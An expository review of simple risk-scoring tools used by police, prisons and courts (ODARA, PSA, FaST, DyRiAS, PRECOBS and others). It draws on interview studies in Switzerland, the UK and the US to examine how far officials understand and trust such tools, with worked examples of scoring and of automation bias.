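# Trust in simple decision-support algorithms among police and justice staff, and why few ask to understand the code

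## What simple decision-support tools compute, and what it means to understand one

A simple decision-support tool is a scored checklist, a short set of fixed rules or a small linear model (a weighted sum of a few facts) that advises an official, who then makes the decision. Police, prisons and courts use such tools mainly to judge risk, such as whether a man reported for hitting his partner will do it again or whether a defendant will turn up for trial. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, traces the idea to criminal justice work in the 1920s. Tools for predicting reoffending have traditionally kept that early form, a short table of whole-number points, according to *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020).

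Assessing domestic abuse cases is a common use of these tools in policing. The Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA) is a 13-item checklist that the Ontario Provincial Police built with researchers at a mental health centre. Police in Vienna have also used it (Lepuschitz, 2024). Swiss sentence-enforcement and probation offices sort incoming cases with a program named FaST (Fall-Screening-Tool). In the United States, many courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when judges decide whether, and on what conditions, to release someone before trial. In Utah, software calculates the score when a jail books the defendant, and the judge receives the result (Utah Courts, *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions*).

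### Points and rules

Most of these tools take one of two forms, one of which is the scored questionnaire. Each answer carries points, the points add up to a total, and cut-offs turn the total into a band such as "low" or "high". ODARA is one of the simplest examples. An officer who fills in the State of New Jersey's *ODARA Scoring Form* gives each item a 1 or a 0 and adds them up. The PSA is slightly more complex. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the project that helps American courts use the tool, lists nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges and earlier failures to appear. Different subsets of the nine, with different points, produce three totals. Two become scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and the third becomes a "violence flag" that is either present or absent. A locally written table then matches scores to release conditions,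 so the same score can lead to different conditions in different places.

The other form is a set of if-then rules. The British DASH checklist for domestic abuse works partly this way. Under the thresholds in SafeLives' *DASH resources*, a case with 14 or more "yes" ticks normally goes to a meeting where local agencies plan protection for high-risk victims. Practitioners can also refer a case with fewer ticks if they have serious concerns or see that police callouts are increasing.

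FaST mixes the two forms. According to the *Manual Fall-Screening-Tool* (2018), the staff handbook of ROS, the Swiss programme behind FaST, the tool adds points for factors such as earlier convictions and deducts them for others, such as being over 50. A case reaches category C, which sends it to forensic psychologists, only if it has enough points and also meets at least one entry criterion, such as a sexual offence or a violent offence above a certain gravity. If someone has committed a serious violent or sexual offence but has too few points for category C, the tool adds a star to the category and a specialist has to look at the case.

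With machine learning, a program instead searches past data for whatever pattern predicts best. The result may be a formula with too many interacting parts to work out on paper, but it can also be a short points table that looks as if people wrote it, so how simple a table looks is a poor guide to where it came from. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) includes such a table for predicting arrest within three years of release. It has five terms, with points such as 1 and −1, and a machine-learning algorithm chose both the factors and the numbers.

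### An invented example

Suppose a police force gives its officers a five-question form for domestic abuse calls. A total score of 0 to 3 is low risk and shows green, 4 to 7 is medium and shows amber, and 8 to 11 is high and shows red.

| Question | Points for "yes" | The case | The same case, weapon missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat with a weapon? | 3 | yes | no |
| Earlier assault on the partner? | 3 | no | no |
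| Recent separation? | 2 | yes | yes |
| Breach of a court order? | 2 | no | no |
| Substance misuse? | 1 | yes | yes |
| **Total** | 11 at most | **6, medium** | **3, low** |

The addition is correct in both columns. The error in the last column came earlier, perhaps because the victim mentioned the knife late in a long account, after the officer had already ticked "no". A supervisor who looked only at the resulting green band would see no sign of the error.

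The officer sees five questions in plain language and a colour, but not the points, the reason "low" stops at 3 rather than 2, or the share of people in the green band who went on to hurt someone. The form would look the same whether that share was one in fifty or one in five.

Even the arithmetic can surprise someone who has only seen the screen. There are 32 ways to answer five yes/no questions, and here 8 of them come out low, 16 medium and 8 high. The colour depends on which questions are answered "yes", though an officer might reasonably guess that it depends on how many. Separation plus substance misuse gives low, while a weapon threat plus an earlier assault gives medium. A weapon threat alone gives low, which plenty of officers would want to know and some would object to.

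Tools differ in how much of their scoring is public. The PSA's points are published. New Jersey's ODARA form also includes a sample sentence on what a score has meant in practice, which states that over 53% of men who scored 5 assaulted a partner again within an average of five years. Less is public about Spain's VioGén system, in which police answer 39 items. According to *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), the psychologist in charge declined to give AlgorithmWatch the exact formula.

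### Four things to understand

"Understanding" such a tool can mean at least four things: knowing what goes into it, knowing how it turns answers into a score, knowing where its weights came from and how well they have worked since, and knowing when it fails. A user can have one kind of understanding without the others.

Knowing the inputs means knowing what counts as a "yes". On ODARA's confinement item, barring an exit counts but cutting off the telephone does not. On the threats item, a threat to the family dog does not count. The victim's fear of another assault counts only if the victim voiced it in the first report. Two officers who both find the questions obvious could still fill in the form differently. NPCC's *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (2025), a statement from the council of UK police chiefs, acknowledges a similar problem with the DASH checklist, which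 a review begun in 2015 found first responders applying inconsistently. The tool the chiefs now recommend for frontline officers, DARA, uses open questions instead.

The scoring rule consists of the points, the cut-offs and any extra conditions, and this is mostly what a reader learns from source code. For the invented form, the relevant code would be a few lines long, with five numbers and two cut-offs, and would show what a weapon threat alone scores. It would also show how the program treats a blank answer, which matters (ODARA allows up to five unknown items and then adjusts the total with a separate table). The code is also useful because someone has to check that the software matches the published points. But for a simple tool, a one-page table of points and conditions would tell an ordinary user nearly everything the code would.

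Users may have little reason to learn the rule even where it is public. APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) requires every report to list the person's result on all nine factors. It also says that calculating scores by hand is "strictly prohibited", to avoid human error, so an official can work with the PSA for years without ever adding up a score. Similarly, FaST staff need a training module but no specialist knowledge, because they mostly copy entries from the criminal record and the program does the weighting.

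A tool's code shows almost nothing about where its weights came from. A "3" in a program looks the same whether it is based on half a million cases or on somebody's hunch. *Interpretable Machine Learning* notes that experts wrote some scoring systems without any data, while others came from rounding the output of a regression, a standard method for estimating how strongly each factor goes with an outcome. *A brief actuarial assessment for the prediction of wife assault recidivism* (2004) reports that ODARA's makers followed 589 offenders from police records for almost five years and used regression to pick 13 items from a larger pool. The PSA's developers used about 750,000 cases and then tested the tool on another 500,000 from a different mix of places, according to APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021). That second step, called validation, tests a tool's predictions against what later happened,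 and is ideally done by people other than its makers.

Developers often simplify a tool only after the statistical analysis is done. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) quotes two criminologists, Duwe and Kim, who describe it as commonplace to replace finely tuned regression weights with simple points so that a tool is easier to use and interpret. An official who finds the points easy to follow is therefore seeing a simplified version of the analysis, and the simplification can reduce accuracy. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, a law review article mainly about machine learning, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that understanding why a model's rules are what they are requires looking at how people developed it, not just explaining the model itself. Their argument also applies, with little change, to a five-item checklist.

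Nobody can tell from the rule alone when a tool will fail. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to one who did not. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. *A brief actuarial assessment for the prediction of wife assault recidivism* reported 0.77 for ODARA. *Predictive Properties of the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA)* (Olver, Pelletier and Hegel, 2022) reported 0.58 to 0.67, depending on the outcome, for the same checklist and addition when tested on 300 men in northern Saskatchewan, nearly all of them Indigenous. Such differences are presumably why APPR tells courts to validate the PSA locally and to repeat the validation every few years.

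Users can also misunderstand a correct score, for example by finding the lowest possible ODARA score reassuring. Under the tool's 2021 norms, that score corresponds to a 7% chance of a new assault within five years. Hanson, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The incidence of police contact for intimate partner violence*, convert this to 1.44% a year, more than four times the 0.32% rate for men in general in three Canadian police areas. With FaST, the likely mistake is to read category A as "low risk". According to its manual, the program measures only how much further assessment a case needs, not the risk of reoffending, so a case manager can know the points well and still misunderstand the result.

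The meaning of a score can change while the scoring rule stays the same, and an officer who had memorised the rule would not notice. On Waypoint Centre's website for *The Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment Training Program*, ODARA's makers say that the scoring criteria have not changed, but that new comparison norms and reoffending estimates came out in 2026 and that training in a new way of interpreting scores will follow in 2027.

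Kroll (2018) makes the general version of this argument in *The fallacy of inscrutability*. He thinks that careful validation and a record of the choices and assumptions behind the design do much more to make software understandable than detailed accounts of its mechanism. The mechanism still seems to matter to a person whose score is wrong, since the cause may be a bug. That is a reason for somebody competent to inspect the code, but it's less clear that it is a reason for every officer to.

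### Believing, knowing, trusting, following

Perceived comprehensibility is how well users believe they understand a tool. Actual understanding is what they can correctly say about its inputs, scoring, origin and errors when tested. An interviewer who asks officers whether their form is easy to follow learns about perceived comprehensibility. Testing actual understanding requires a question like "What colour does a weapon threat give on its own?" The two can differ even when officers answer honestly, because an officer who says "yes, it's easy" may be thinking of the questions, the part of the tool they see every day.

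Trust can similarly be divided into stated trust, which is the confidence in a tool that people report when asked, and reliance, which is how far their decisions follow its output. An officer may insist that experience always comes first and still accept every colour the form produces, or may praise the form but ignore its result whenever it differs from their own judgement.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than the situation calls for because one assumes that it works. It is hard to measure because someone has to decide how much checking would have been enough. Automation bias means following a wrong automated output, or missing something because the system did not flag it. In the invented case, an officer who accepts the green band without reviewing the answers is complacent, even if green is correct. The officer shows automation bias if green is wrong because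 of the missed weapon and they rely on it to close the case.

McClory Tiarks (2026) lists transparency and overreliance among the risks of AI in probation that need attention. Simple tools raise a different concern from systems that nobody can read, because their users tend not to find them opaque. Swiss officials told interviewers that their tools were easy to follow, and none thought it necessary to know the programming. This apparent simplicity could encourage checking, since a sum of five numbers is easy to verify and an officer who knows the points can quickly spot a strange result. It could also lead to unchecked trust, because an officer who finds the questions obvious may conclude that there is nothing left to check, and would then not catch the missed weapon in the example.

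## Interviews with Swiss police and prison-system officials

In an interview study at the University of St. Gallen, none of the officials thought it necessary to know how the tools were programmed. Simmler, Brunner and colleagues (2022) asked in *Smart criminal justice* which algorithms the Swiss police and prison authorities were using, why they had acquired them and what users thought of them. Their questionnaire covered ten topics, including procurement, legal foundations and communication with the public. Only one topic was how the tools worked, and the published results on it are short.

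Policing and prisons in Switzerland are mainly the responsibility of the 26 cantons. The researchers wrote to the cantonal justice and police departments and asked them to suggest people who worked with algorithmic tools. Between April 2019 and February 2020, they held 25 interviews with 32 people from 14 cantons. Of those interviewed, 21 worked for the police and 11 in the prison system. Another 23 people answered by email, but the researchers used those answers only for their overview of the tools in use.

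Of the 32 interviewees, 71% held leading positions, mostly as heads of specialised units, and only two were computer scientists. The study is therefore better evidence about people who choose or run a tool than about those who fill it in after a domestic abuse call. The researchers acknowledge that departments may have put forward people who shared the department's attitude, and a department that has paid for a tool has some reason to send someone who likes it. They also acknowledge that confidentiality may have kept some interviewees from speaking freely.

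### Tools for assessing individuals

The best-known answers concern threat management, in which specialised police units try to identify people who may commit serious violence and intervene before they do. Most police forces in German-speaking Switzerland used an algorithm-based instrument for this, and the researchers describe three. DyRiAS, a web-based program from a German company, estimates the likelihood of severe violence against an intimate partner. An online questionnaire from a Swiss institute assesses radicalisation, but the researchers could not find out how the institute had developed it. Six cantons used a third instrument, for extremism, domestic violence and stalking. Its users work through eight dimensions of a case, and it produces no risk figure.

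None of the respondents expressed concern about understanding such systems and their results. Most were convinced that it was easy to trace how the systems worked, and nobody thought that using a tool required an in-depth understanding of its programming. Users also tended not to question how the makers had developed the algorithm and its variables.

The words "in-depth" and "programming" limit the finding. An official can think it unnecessary to study a program and still want to see the points table or the error rate. The article does not report separate answers about those, or how many people the finding covers. The finding appears in the discussion of police tools for assessing individuals, so "nobody" may mean none of a dozen or so people.

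The interview answers are harder to take at face value for DyRiAS. Users answer its 39 items in plain language, much as they would on a paper checklist, but at least 50 interacting rules, arranged in several layers, turn those responses into a total score and four further results. Simmler and colleagues report that respondents knew nothing about the detailed weighting or how the items interacted. Citing a 2012 publication on the tool, they add that a person could not do the calculation unaided.

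Interacting rules are much harder to follow than a sum. Suppose the police force with the five-question form adds a rule that the form shows red whenever there is both a weapon threat and a recent separation, whatever the total. The case with 6 points changes from amber to red. An officer who had memorised all five point values and both cut-offs would still expect amber. The added rule changes the colour in 3 of the 32 possible sets of answers.

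With 39 questions, there are 741 pairs of items that could interact, as well as larger groups. If every question has a yes/no answer, there are about 550 billion possible sets of answers. Nobody learns such a system by using it for a few years. DyRiAS involves no machine learning, people wrote its rules in advance, and its screen looks simple, but it stretches the idea of a simple decision-support tool.

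This doesn't prove that DyRiAS users overestimated their understanding. The article pools answers about several tools, and a user of the instrument without a risk figure could be right that it hides no calculation. DyRiAS users may also have known that they did not understand the weighting and not minded. The results fit both possibilities. An interviewer could have tested which was true by describing a case, asking the official to predict the DyRiAS score, and asking how confident the official was in the prediction. The study included no such test, so it measured how understandable officials found the tools and provided only incidental evidence of how well they understood them.

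Even users who knew the rules would lack much of the information they need. Kayser-Bril (2020) reports in *Swiss police automated crime predictions but has little to show for it* that the vendor of DyRiAS claims it correctly identifies 8 out of 10 potentially dangerous people. Another study found that 6 out of 10 people it flagged should have counted as harmless, which the company disputes. Both figures can be true. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 men are dangerous, and a tool flags 40 of them along with 60 harmless men. It has found 8 out of 10 dangerous men, but 6 out of 10 of its flags are wrong. An officer who had heard only the vendor's figure might think a flagged man was 80% likely to be dangerous, when in this example the likelihood is 40%.

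### PRECOBS and the software for crime analysis

PRECOBS, another German program, forecasts where burglaries will happen next, based on the observation that one burglary often leads to others nearby. It compares details of a recent burglary from police records, such as the time, place and method, with stored criteria. Some methods of breaking in suggest that the burglar will return to the area, while the use of a key suggests the opposite. If the details fit, the program marks the area as at risk, and the police decide whether to send patrols. The program adds new burglaries and the results of earlier forecasts to its data, but its predictions follow if-then rules that people entered beforehand.

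Three cantons used PRECOBS at the time of the interviews. Two of their three representatives said its functioning was clearly understandable, and the third described the algorithm as not fully transparent. Three people are too few to support a percentage, and it is unclear who was right. The third official may have understood the program less well than the others, or may have examined it closely enough to notice what was missing.

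The basic idea of PRECOBS takes one sentence to explain, which could be why two of the three users interviewed found it clear. Two of the three were explicitly positive about its output, but outside evidence that it works is weaker. Kayser-Bril found that burglaries fell by 44% across Switzerland between 2012–2014 and 2017–2019, but by less in Zürich and Aargau, two of the cantons with PRECOBS. This comparison is crude, since cantons differ in many other ways, but it provides no evidence that PRECOBS works. *Beyond Effectiveness* (Vepřek et al., 2020) describes a Max Planck Institute evaluation in Germany, which stressed how difficult it was to draw robust statistical inferences about whether PRECOBS lowered crime.

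Interviewees raised no transparency concerns about crime-analysis software. Much of this software is little more than a well-organised database. PICAR, from the University of Lausanne, stores the time, place and method of property crimes so that human analysts can look for series of linked crimes. PICSEL does a similar job for online crime and can, for example, flag an email address that appears in several cases.

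Simmler and colleagues say officials were unconcerned because none of the applications involved complex calculations. But their own list includes IBM's Watson Content Analyzer, which some police forces were using to go through large amounts of seized digital evidence. The researchers describe it as running on machine learning and language processing. As with DyRiAS, officials were unworried about a tool whose workings they could hardly have followed.

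In this case they may have had a better reason. An analyst can check a program's link between two documents by opening both, but nobody can check a violence score that way, because the violence has not happened yet. If the police intervene and no violence follows, they will not know whether the score was wrong or the intervention worked.

### The prison triage tool

FaST, the program that sorts incoming cases into categories A, B and C, is much closer to the five-question form than DyRiAS is. Simmler and colleagues class it as a simple linear model. The German-speaking cantons had introduced it in 2018 as part of a common approach to sentence enforcement. The French- and Italian-speaking cantons were developing their own version.

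The article does not report separately on whether prison staff found this fairly simple tool easy to follow. In general, most users found the workings of their algorithms accessible, even if they did not always understand the empirical basis or the detailed calculations. Interviewees praised the triage for giving the cantons a common language for talking about cases.

People can use the same terms and still understand them differently. Even those who have studied FaST sometimes take its categories for levels of risk, when they indicate the need for further assessment. The journalist Kayser-Bril, who reviewed the system for AlgorithmWatch, describes category A as meaning no risk of reoffending. The researchers Simmler and Canova come close to the same reading in *The Rise of Algorithms in the Criminal Justice System*, a short article on the St. Gallen project, where they write that the tool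 screens offenders for risk of relapse. A busy case worker could presumably misread the categories in the same way.

Kayser-Bril cites a 2013 University of Zürich study of an earlier version of the tool. Only a quarter of the prisoners in category C reoffended after release, and four in five of those who reoffended had been in the lower categories, A and B. These are not straightforward error rates if the categories indicate the need for assessment, but anyone who took A or B as an all-clear would have been badly misled. The authorities released a new version in 2017, and as of 2020 nobody had published a review of it.

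The triage may also matter more than its simple design suggests. Simmler and colleagues saw no automated decisions in forensic assessment, "at least after the triage algorithm identified the need" for a closer look. An expert who receives a case can use other instruments and disagree with all of them, but a case that the program sorts into the lowest category may never reach an expert.

### Why the officials were not worried

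Simmler and colleagues cautiously offer two explanations for the uncritical attitude, that the tools are relatively simple and that they play a marginal role. The researchers think the marginal role might explain at least part of the attitude. Respondents unanimously said that no measure or intervention rested on a tool's result alone, and they called the tools guidelines, checklists or starting points.

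Respondents' comments about other technology give some support to the first explanation. They recognised that transparency and traceability were important for more complex algorithms. They seem to have followed the reasonable principle that complicated tools need explaining and simple ones don't. But to apply it, an official has to know which kind of tool they are using. Someone who sees DyRiAS's 39 plain questions but has never seen its 50 rules is likely to mistake it for a simple tool.

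A proper test would involve asking the same questions of similar officials who use an openly complex risk tool. The Swiss authorities had no such tool for assessing people, so the study has no comparison group. Interviewees were equally relaxed about the study's two exceptions, DyRiAS and the IBM software, which is slight evidence against actual simplicity as the explanation. Apparent simplicity fits better, at least for DyRiAS, but two cases can't settle the question.

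The second explanation is also plausible, since people have little reason to study something they give little weight. However, the same respondents described considerable influence from the tools, which structured their assessments, made sure they covered all the relevant factors, and required them to give reasons for their ratings. A questionnaire's choice of questions can affect a decision even if everyone ignores the total score. So "marginal" may accurately describe the score but not the tool as a whole.

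A third possible explanation is that respondents had what the researchers called a "basic level of trust" in the people who had created the tools for assessing individuals. Most were likewise convinced that data protection was in order, because data protection authorities supervise the police and prisons. In both cases, officials left the checking to others, which can be a sensible division of labour but only works if others do check.

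The researchers say that most of the tools had at the time been evaluated only by the companies and institutes that developed them, and that the authorities had not yet evaluated their effectiveness internally. Their account of how officials felt about this is a little hard to follow. They report that critics of the tools pointed to the lack of independent evaluations, but they are also surprised that none of the interviewees criticised developers for testing their own products. Perhaps the critics wanted independent studies but did not object to developers doing their own. All of the respondents said they would like a scientific evaluation, if one was possible.

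Respondents occasionally wished for more background information about how a tool worked. Some lacked trust in the algorithms, and a few openly mistrusted the developers. It is unclear from the article whether these people were themselves users. This matters because officials whose cantons had decided against a tool were almost always critical, while those who had acquired one tended to be convinced of its usefulness. If most of the mistrust came from non-users, then users may look trusting partly because those with doubts never acquired a tool, and familiarity with a simple tool would explain little of their trust.

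The researchers did not think the relaxed attitude was good enough. They want officials to have enough technical know-how to apply the tools properly and justify the results, and they warn against "blind and unreflective trust" in developers. They do not specify how much know-how that is, or whether it includes any knowledge of code.

### The gut-feeling paradox

The interviewers also asked officials what they would do if the algorithm's result differed from their own impression. Almost all said they would trust their gut feeling. They would question the result, check whether it was plausible and, if necessary, override it.

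Yet many of the same people valued the tools because a result that matched their own judgment gave them confidence and helped them convince others. If the police want to withdraw somebody's firearms licence, for example, an officer's sense that the person is threatening will not be enough, but a program's risk assessment can support the case. One respondent thought that relying on gut feeling alone would be like playing the lottery.

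Officials treat the tool's result as extra security when it agrees with them and set it aside when it does not. Simmler and colleagues call this the "gut-feeling paradox". They ask whether a tool used this way affects decisions at all, or only supplies "pseudo-legitimation" for what officials would have done anyway. They add that frequent overriding could make a tool useless, but that only the ability to override really keeps humans in charge.

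This seems reassuring for anyone who fears that officials blindly follow a score, but an official who questions only surprising results will catch only the errors that produce them. On the domestic abuse form, for example, the missed weapon changed the result from amber to green. An officer who left the house alarmed would find green odd, go back through the answers and perhaps discover the mistake, but one who had found the situation fairly harmless would see green as confirmation and close the case. Experiments on selective adherence can test whether officials really behave like this.

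A score that matches an officer's impression may also be weaker confirmation than it feels, because the same officer often answers the questions behind the score. An introductory chapter in Gless and Avedisian (2026), *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Strafrechtspflege*, a Swiss book on AI in criminal justice, warns about checklist wording such as "very violent", which people will judge differently. An officer with a bad feeling about a man is presumably more likely to tick that box. This raises the score, which the officer then reads as support for the bad feeling, although the feeling partly produced it.

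Experience rarely shows whether the algorithm or an official's gut feeling was right. The same chapter notes that some people stay locked up although they would never have reoffended. Nobody can observe what they would have done outside, so their cases do not show up as mistakes. This problem affects both the algorithm and gut feeling, and an official could overestimate risk for twenty years without any case showing it.

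The paradox also calls for caution because the officials were describing a hypothetical situation, and professionals have an obvious motive to present themselves as independent of a checklist. Simmler and Canova write that respondents "admitted" to following their feelings when in doubt, though, which sounds more like a confession than a boast. The researchers did not watch anyone make a decision or count how often officials departed from a result, so the interviews provide evidence of stated trust, not of reliance. Egbert and Heimstädt note a similar gap in predictive policing research in a German research outline. An earlier study, which dealt largely with PRECOBS, relied mainly on documents and interviews, and its researchers did not accompany the patrols that acted on the forecasts.

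If a tool is useful partly because it convinces others, it matters whether they can examine it, and in Switzerland they often could not. The co-director of an organisation that supports victims of domestic violence told AlgorithmWatch that when its staff took on a case, they did not know whether the police had used DyRiAS. In the same article, Moritz Büchi, a researcher at the University of Zürich, worried that ready-made prediction tools acquire a "cloak of objectivity" that discourages critical thinking. This worry applies at least as much to the judge or supervisor who receives a score as to the officer who produced it, because the officer knows how uncertain some of the answers were.

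### Swiss tools since the interviews

The interviews are now more than six years old, and the tools in use have changed. AlgorithmWatch's *Precobs* (2023) records that the canton of Basel-Landschaft stopped using PRECOBS in 2020 because it no longer met the canton's increased requirements for crime analysis. Solothurn decided against PRECOBS and uses PICAR. When the St. Gallen study was done, some of the cantons that had acquired DyRiAS had already partly abandoned it.

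Threat management has kept growing. In 2021 the federal government and the cantons signed a plan that commits every canton to introducing it. By January 2026, 12 cantons had a full system, 8 had part of one, 5 were planning one and 1 had not yet decided, according to Arbeitsgruppe Kantonales Bedrohungsmanagement's *Kantonales Bedrohungsmanagement Schweiz* (2026).

These systems have common quality standards, which police specialists wrote in 2022 and a national working group last updated in March 2026. *Grundlagenpapier zur Definition von Qualitätsstandards für ein Kantonales Bedrohungsmanagement (KBM)* (Brunner, Baumberger and colleagues, 2022) allows specialist units to use suitable, "scientifically grounded" instruments for screening and risk assessment. (The lead author is Reinhard Brunner of the Zürich cantonal police, not Simone Brunner of the St. Gallen study.) The standards name no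 instrument and do not define "scientifically grounded". They require continuing training for specialists, mainly so that everyone involved has the same understanding of threat management, but they do not require users to know how an instrument calculates its result.

The St. Gallen group continued to work on the subject after the interviews, and Simmler (2021), in *Smart Criminal Justice*, brought together contributions on the legal, criminological and administrative sides of the same tools. The group's first report on the project, Simmler, Brunner and Schedler's *Smart Criminal Justice* (2020), had already called for more expertise among the authorities. When that report came out, the University of St. Gallen's *Study on the use of algorithms by the Swiss police* (2020) summarised one of its main demands, that independent researchers should evaluate how such tools work and what effects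 they have. The 2026 standards call for evaluations, including systematic analyses of homicides, to find weaknesses in threat management, but they do not say that outsiders should carry them out or that the risk instruments themselves need testing.

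## Interviews and fieldwork in other police forces and courts

British and American officials seem to have been as uninterested in source code as the Swiss interviewees, but many trusted their tools much less. UK officers told researchers that predictions were obvious or biased, and one judge in Pennsylvania did not believe that the county had a sentencing risk tool. The comparison with Switzerland is loose because some of these tools are more complex than a scored checklist, and some forecast where crime will happen rather than who will commit it.

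### Keen users with a rough idea

The interviews most similar to the Swiss ones took place in a mid-sized English police force. For *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) interviewed seven of its staff in 2018, each for about an hour. The interviews covered a program that scores suspects and convicted offenders in the force's records. Since 2016, the force had used the scores to help decide whom to investigate, arrest or offer support first.

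The program calculates the score by multiplying a person's estimated risk of reoffending by a harm score. A decision tree, which is a branching series of if-then questions, estimates the risk from how often and how recently the person has offended. A statistical procedure built the tree from two years of data on prolific offenders. The harm score adds up fixed values for each crime in the person's career, such as 100 for murder and 40 for burglary.

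Officers could see the total score and its components, open the case files behind it, and read a spreadsheet that explained how the program calculated the reoffending risk. The interviewees still knew only in general terms how the scores were calculated. Marciniak thinks their trust depended more on finding the scores plausible and being able to trace them back to the files.

An officer who knew only that the score combined risk and harm would be unlikely to guess some things they might want to know. For example, if the harm values simply add up, three burglaries (120) count for more than one murder (100), although the developers had adjusted the values to put violent crime ahead of property crime.

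The manager responsible for introducing the software had suggested all seven interviewees, who were "power users". As Marciniak points out, they probably liked the software more than their colleagues did, and seven people are too few to represent a police force. But if even the keenest users had not learned the calculation, the average officer presumably hadn't either.

Officials in Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, were at least as enthusiastic. *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions* (Hartmann and Wenzelburger, 2021) draws on six interviews with people such as court officials, lawyers and county administrators about two risk tools. The first, PROXY, uses only a person's age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests. The second, COMPAS, has 137 questions and follows if PROXY gives a medium or high result and the suspect agrees after talking to a lawyer.

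Decision-makers were very open to these tools, although they sometimes did not fully know how the tools worked internally. They valued the tools for being "research-based". One compared sentencing without them to throwing a dart at a board, and said that they "bring a level of certainty" to the analysis of a person. Hartmann and Wenzelburger take the remark as a sign that practitioners read more into risk scores than a statistical probability, which is the most a score can give.

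Such a misreading could matter a good deal because, according to one interviewee, a low result on PROXY could lead to a person never being charged.

The interviewees worried that the software might discriminate and that the data behind it might not fit Eau Claire. Local validation could have addressed both concerns. The county had already replaced an earlier instrument because it predicted reoffending poorly, so someone there had been paying attention to how well these tools worked.

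Hartmann and Wenzelburger had expected officials to welcome the scores partly as a way to shift blame if someone they released reoffended. None of the practitioners gave this as a reason, but the researchers did not ask about it directly and acknowledge that interviewees may have preferred not to mention it. Most of the six had also helped decide whether and how to introduce the tools, which gave them a reason to describe the results favourably. In the English force, a chief inspector worried instead about being held to account for missing a high score that was already in the system.

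### Officers who doubted the data

Scepticism was much more common among the 40 members of four UK police organisations whom Sandhu and Fussey (2020) interviewed in 2017 and 2019 for *The ‘uberization of policing’?*. The interviews covered software that predicts where crime will happen or who will be involved. Some of this software is fairly simple. PredPol, a well-known program for forecasting crime locations, uses only the type, place and time of past crimes.

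Some of the people developing the software were optimistic. A chief inspector imagined an app that would direct officers to risky streets the way Uber directs drivers to passengers. Many officers who had tried such programs were less impressed and complained that the programs told them what they already knew, such as that shopping malls have a lot of retail theft. An officer who specialised in domestic violence felt disrespected by the idea that a machine could replace their expertise.

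They also had detailed objections to the data. Police records show what officers chose to record and how they labelled it, so a prediction partly repeats earlier police decisions. One officer pointed out that the police disproportionately stop young black men, so a program using stop-and-search records would lead them to target the same group. Another said that when police go to hotspots, "hotspots get hotter", because the extra visits produce extra records.

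*Cop code and conduct*, which draws on four ethnographic studies at the Netherlands Police, gives some support to these doubts. It describes how street-level officers, organisational dynamics and practical concerns shape the police reports that algorithms use as data.

The UK sceptics thus understood fairly well what went into their tools, and this made them less trusting. Swiss officials, by contrast, tended not to question how developers had chosen the variables. Officers who produce the records themselves may be in a better position to doubt them. Few of the complaints that Sandhu and Fussey report were about being unable to follow the algorithm. They discuss opaque "black box" software mainly when reviewing other people's criticisms. They add that many predictive tools in the UK are not particularly complex, and that commercial secrecy is often the bigger obstacle to explaining them.

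Some officers said they would switch the software off, or leave it on and rarely follow it. These were self-reports, like the Swiss officials' answers. Sandhu and Fussey also attended police workshops and meetings, but their published analysis relies on the interviews.

*Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, by Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, analyses 101 sets of field notes from an experiment in Philadelphia in 2015 and 2016. Eight researchers wrote the notes after joining patrol officers for about 100 eight-hour shifts. For each shift, a program called HunchLab selected three squares in each police district, each 500 feet across, and the officers in the study had orders to concentrate on them.

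Many officers had a low opinion of the program's squares. Two complained that a homicide had happened a block outside one of the squares, and that the program had not moved the square afterwards. They had also received roughly the same squares three nights in a row without any violence there.

These complaints are less damning than they sound, because the squares were tiny. Suppose the program picks a square with a 1% chance of a violent crime during a shift, compared with 0.1% for an average square. That square is ten times as dangerous as average, yet officers who patrol it for three nights will see no violence about 97% of the time. Officers needed to know how rarely even a good forecast comes true, and reading the code would not have shown them that.

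Ratcliffe and colleagues describe the software as a black box to officers, who could not see its data or algorithms. But the officers they quote mostly wanted a say in the forecasts. One said the researchers should "come and ask street officers" where the squares belonged. Others doubted that any computer could predict crime.

The same department generally accepted its crime-mapping software, even though it used the same crime data and presumably few patrol officers could have explained how it worked either. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that the maps were more acceptable because they showed what had already happened and left the interpretation to officers. The maps also came without orders to stay in a particular place. If this is right, officers objected to the black box largely because they didn't want to take instructions from it.

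### Tools that people ignored

In Pennsylvania, judges hardly used their tool. The state introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020, ten years after the legislature called for one. It is a simple table that gives points for age, gender, criminal record and other factors, for a total between 0 and 18. For example, people under 21 get 5 points for their age, and people over 49 get none.

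Judges do not see a defendant's total risk score. If the risk is low or high, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information", which suggests ordering a background report before sentencing. For everyone in between, it shows "NA". A judge who sees only "Additional Information" cannot tell whether the tool rated the defendant as low or high risk. The sentencing commission had removed a more detailed display after years of public criticism, much of it about racial bias.

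For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges from five counties, three probation officers, and four current or former members of the commission's staff. Only two judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected whether they ordered a report. Five called it "useless" or "worthless". The commission's data also showed no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports, so the finding does not depend only on the judges' accounts.

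Pruss could also compare the judges' descriptions of the tool with how it works, which makes this one of the few interview studies with some evidence of what users actually understood. All but two judges had at least one misconception. Some thought the tool showed them risk scores, or that they had to do something to generate the assessment. The judge who doubted that the county had such a tool phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check.

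Judges may know even less about risk tools than these interviews suggest. Pruss approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk probably knew more than average about the tools. Some who declined gave their lack of knowledge as a reason.

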